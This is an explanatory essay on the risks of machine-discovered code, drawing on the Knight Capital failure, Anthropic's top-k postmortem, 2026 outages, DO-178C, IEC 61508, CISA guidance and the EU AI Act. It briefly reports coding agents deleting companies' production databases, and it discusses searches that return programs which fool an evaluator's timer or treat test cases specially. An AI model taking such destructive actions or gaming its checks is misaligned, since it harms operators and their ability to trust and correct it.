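Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong at the firm on 1 August 2012. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a parent order had been filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled.

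In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million.

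For nine years, Power Peg had behaved like a local intron, code that doesn't change a program's output for the inputs it actually receives. Someone who read the function could have learned its purpose and still missed the danger, which depended on a counter in another part of the router and a flag in code that hadn't been written yet. AlphaDev's sorting routine similarly depends on an earlier step.

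Knight's engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers. Returning to the old version is normally a sensible first response, but here the old version still contained Power Peg and customers' orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to fail too. A fallback is safe only if the old code can handle the inputs it will now receive.

The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the loss, as could a retest of Power Peg in 2005. Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff didn't generally read such messages. According to the SEC's order, Knight also had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control would be especially useful for machine-discovered code, because it can stop a runaway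 program even if nobody understands it.

A rule meant to prevent this kind of failure had been in force since July 2011. It required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, regardless of how their software was produced. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

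### A fast approximation at Anthropic

Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one at random from the most likely. Some of Anthropic's servers use Google's TPUs, and their programs go through XLA, the compiler whose output AlphaEvolve edited for FlashAttention. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how a fault in XLA affected how Claude chose tokens in the summer of 2025.

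In December 2024, engineers noticed that the program sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. In a simplified example, the best token has a probability of 0.3011, which the 16-bit format stores as about 0.3008. If one step finds the highest probability in 32-bit numbers, and a second step keeps only tokens that reach it in 16-bit numbers, the second step drops the best token because 0.3008 is less than 0.3011.

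In August 2025, the engineers fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in approximate top-k, a different operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, although any errors were supposed to be limited to the least likely tokens. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to two other models.

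The fault was hard to reproduce. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. On TPUs, the errors depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and initial trials on a small group of servers missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

A team therefore needs to test a discovered kernel on its own as well as in the complete model, because the model can compensate for a faulty kernel well enough to pass. If the kernel computes an approximation, the team can compare its output with an exact result, using the same batch sizes and compiled program as in production.

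The workaround also shows a risk of simplifying code. The engineers knew why they had added it and had a good reason to remove it, but it also had an effect that nobody had intended. A search can keep a line of code for such an effect without anyone knowing why it is needed. While investigating, the engineers found that exact top-k was no longer much slower than the approximation, so they switched to it. Owners of discovered kernels could likewise check periodically whether the extra speed still justifies the risk.

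### Reports of AI-related outages

In November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, US air traffic, several banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches for security flaws that AI models had found. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that three unnamed people who described private talks to another newspaper gave a similar explanation, but notes that her outlet had not verified it. Most of the affected organisations blamed system upgrades that went wrong.

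This explanation concerns flaws that AI found, not patches that AI wrote, but it is still relevant to review because every patch needs testing. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

Other suspected cases have ordinary explanations. Hanna and Muldowney report in *Why is Everything Breaking?* that the air traffic stoppage was finally put down to newly installed fibre-optic cable. According to Microsoft's initial report on its own outage, which Woodruff (2026) describes in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, a fix released in July contained a fault that made gateway servers lock up under a particular kind of load. The fault caused no trouble for more than three months, until extra traffic reached a gateway with nearly 14% of its capacity already out of service, just as US demand peaked. As servers failed, the system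 moved their users to the remaining ones and overloaded those too.

Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. The case is still relevant to how long a trial of discovered code should last, since a two-week trial would probably have missed this fault. The change was months old when the fault appeared, and engineers could no longer just undo it.

According to Woodruff, Amazon issued a correction after the Financial Times linked its retail outages in March 2026 to AI-assisted changes. Amazon says AI-written code caused none of them. Woodruff believes that unread AI code is a growing danger, but concedes that critics can't point to an outage it has caused. He mentions two coding agents that deleted companies' production databases, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Those agents deleted the data directly, which is a different problem from a program that passes review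 and later fails.

Broader figures suggest that AI-written code causes problems. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of it. Woodruff cites an analysis of about 22,000 developers in which production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily. Those teams may also have released larger changes or been under more pressure, so the increase isn't necessarily due to faults in the AI's code. Neither figure is linked to a specific incident that an operator or investigator traced to particular lines of code.

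The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that machine-discovered code is safe. Few operators have announced that they use it, and an investigator can link a failure to such code only if somebody recorded where the code came from. A bad scheduling rule is also more likely to waste capacity than to cause an outage that anyone investigates.

### DO-178C and code without a requirement

Aviation has some of the strictest software rules. DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual basis for approving software in airliners. It grades software from A to E by how bad the effects of a failure could be. For the upper grades, developers must link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement.

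Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests ran. At grade A, the tests also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If some code never ran, the developers have to find out why. They may have forgotten to write a test or a requirement, or the code may have no purpose.

The standard distinguishes two kinds of code that don't run. Dead code is there by mistake, can't run in any configuration in use and doesn't trace to any requirement, so developers have to remove it. Deactivated code does trace to a requirement, but the designers don't intend it to run in the configuration in use. For example, it might support equipment that only some aircraft have. Developers may keep it if they show that it can't run by accident.

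Under these rules, Knight would have had to delete Power Peg when the requirement for it ended in 2003. If Knight had kept the function as deactivated code, it would have had to show that no order could activate the function, and reusing the flag would have made that impossible.

The same procedure would expose the fault in the evolved squaring program. An engineer who noticed that no test ran the "else" branch could add a test with 10 as the input, and the program would return 0 instead of 100.

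Requirements can also show whether code is safe to delete when test results can't. A simplifier that relies on tests would have correctly deleted Power Peg, but it would also have deleted the "wait" branch from the example job-placing rule, which would have been dangerous. If a written requirement says that a job must wait when no machine has room, the branch stays and gets its own test.

Coverage is less useful for catching code that runs but does the wrong thing on unusual inputs. A test can run every line of a top-k operation without using the batch size that triggers a fault. Most of Gallego's fingerprinting kernels would also have given correct answers in such tests. DO-178C requires developers to analyse a program's longest possible running time, which might reveal the slow branches if the requirements set a time limit for every permitted setting.

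### IEC 61508 and generated code

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Its 2010 edition requires source code to be readable, understandable and testable. A discovered program that nobody could understand would therefore not meet the standard, no matter how well it scored.

A prediction test would be better evidence that code is understandable than short lines and sensible names, which an assessor might accept instead.

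The standard also has rules for development tools, and the strictest apply to tools that can introduce faults into the finished program, such as compilers. Developers need either evidence that such a tool meets its specification or measures to control the faults it might introduce. An evolutionary coding agent would belong in this class, because it writes code that goes into the product.

Evidence about the search itself seems unlikely to help. A compiler's specification requires its output to behave like the source code, but a search only has to find a program with a higher score. The search can therefore work perfectly and still return a program that treats the test cases specially. Developers would have to check each result instead, for example with an equivalence checker that has been proven correct, like CryptOpt's.

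The evaluator is harder to classify. The standard puts test tools in a less strict class because a faulty one can miss an error but can't create one. But in a search, if the evaluator's timer can be fooled, the programs that fool it get the highest scores, and the search builds on them. There is a good case for holding the evaluator to the stricter rules for tools that generate code.

The standard also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in a running system, except at the lowest safety level. This advice covers what a system does in operation, so it wouldn't rule out code that an AI wrote beforehand and that stays unchanged while the system runs.

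### Guidance on operational technology

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as pumps, valves and traffic signals. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives operators voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries.

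The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents. CISA and its partners add that operators may also apply it to other logic-based automation. An operator could therefore follow it for a machine-discovered rule, but its scope includes no expectation that operators do so.

The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models are unreliable and can invent information. An operator can follow this advice and still depend on what a model wrote. For example, a language model might help find a rule for opening a relief valve, which engineers then install on an ordinary controller. The model makes no decision when the valve opens, and the rule won't invent information as it runs, but it may contain a mistake from the search.

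Another gap concerns suppliers. CISA recommends asking vendors how their products use AI and requesting a list of software components. That list could name an AI model that runs inside a device, but it might not show a discovered rule, which may be a few lines in the vendor's own program. An operator would have to ask separately whether an automated search had produced any of the control code.

Much of the agencies' other advice would also suit discovered code. They recommend testing on separate equipment first, logging inputs and outputs, and setting thresholds at which the system returns to conventional or manual control. They also want operators to learn when a system can fail to give reliable results. They suggest trying tools that explain AI decisions, but consider it an open question whether these tools are good enough for operational technology.

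### The EU AI Act and fixed rules

The EU AI Act imposes duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, including safety components in critical infrastructure. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in this category, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

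These duties apply only to programs that count as AI systems. The Act's definition covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A discovered rule is fixed when it goes into use and only calculates an answer. The inference happened during the search, which may have ended months earlier.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) contain good arguments for including such a rule in the definition. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase, and doesn't require every part of the definition to hold during both building and use. It lists search and optimisation methods among AI techniques. A system doesn't have to keep learning after release, so being fixed isn't a reason to exclude it. The Act's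 preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", but the discovered rule wasn't defined by people alone.

The same guidelines contain arguments for excluding discovered heuristics. The European Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, even if they use learned heuristics to do so. One of its examples uses machine learning to allocate power and bandwidth on a satellite, a task similar to assigning jobs to machines. It also excludes classical heuristics, which apply predefined rules instead of learning from data. A discovered heuristic applies a predefined rule when it runs, but the search may have used a great deal of data to choose that rule.

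Google's scheduling rule would probably fall outside the definition because it improves an established kind of optimisation. It is uncertain whether other discovered rules would too. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Even a program that counts as an AI system is high-risk only in a few situations, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret narrowly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that the system must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm, and that the operator must be designated by a government as a critical entity. Systems that only improve efficiency or cost are excluded. In the Commission's examples, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, while one that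 predicts the load on a network isn't. Most of the discovered code that operators have announced makes computing cheaper or faster, so it would be exempt on this ground as well.

The gap matters for code that protects people. Suppose two companies each offer a city a controller that adjusts traffic lights as traffic changes. One uses a neural network, and the other uses a 20-line rule that an evolutionary coding agent found with the same data and simulator. The draft guidelines classify AI systems that do this job as high-risk. If the city's traffic operator is a designated critical entity, then from December 2027 the first company would have to manage risks, keep technical records and provide for human oversight. If the 20-line rule isn't an AI system, the second company would have none of these duties under the Act, even though a mistake in either controller could cause a crash.

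Lighter duties could be justified because people can read 20 lines of code more easily than a neural network. But the exemption wouldn't depend on whether anyone had read or understood those lines. Under the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, which is close to knowing where it will fail. That requirement would be useful for the discovered rule too.

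The Commission could close the gap by stating in its guidelines that a rule selected by an AI search counts as an AI system if it acts as a safety component. Regulators could also base requirements on what software does, as the SEC did in its rule for brokers. That rule would apply to a machine-discovered order router just as it applied to Knight's.

### Tracing Google's scheduling rule to requirements

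Google's scheduling rule, a discovered heuristic, gives each machine the score −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c and m are the shares of the machine's free CPU and memory that a job would take. Nobody has to certify the rule under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, but an engineer could still try to trace each part to a requirement.

| Part | Possible requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borg's separate check that the job fits | Never choose a machine without enough room | Traceable, and outside the search |
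| m/c + c/m | Avoid stranding one resource | Purpose traceable, exact formula not |
| c + m | No published reason to prefer emptier machines | Not traceable |
| Equal weight for all four terms | None known | Not traceable |
| Score when c or m is zero | Return a score for every permitted job | Requirement clear, but the excerpt doesn't meet it |

Testing every line adds little here because the formula has no branches, so a single ordinary job runs all of it. DO-178C also requires tests with abnormal inputs. One such input, a job that requests no CPU, would expose the possible division by zero.

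A team could make the untraceable parts look traceable by writing a requirement such as "the score shall equal −(c + m + m/c + c/m)" after the search. Every term would then have a requirement and every test would pass, but nobody would understand the rule any better. DO-178C partly guards against this by requiring developers to justify any requirement that doesn't follow from a higher-level one and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Those assessors could reject "it scored well" as a justification.

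Engineers could look for a better one by experiment. They could remove c + m, run the simulator again and measure how much more capacity the rule strands, then do the same with different weights. They would have a measured reason to keep the term if it helps on many kinds of workload, and could delete it if it helps only on one week's data. Such experiments can justify a term without explaining why it helps, so engineers would have to repeat them when the workload changes.

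How much of this work is necessary depends on what the rule can damage. At DO-178C's lower grades, developers don't have to trace individual lines of source code. Borg's separate check prevents a poor score from overloading a machine, which is a good reason to put the rule in a low grade. That reason would not be enough if the same machines also handled emergency calls, because a bad ranking could leave an urgent job waiting and Borg's check doesn't limit waiting times. The team would then have to limit waiting times outside the rule or hold the rule to a higher grade.
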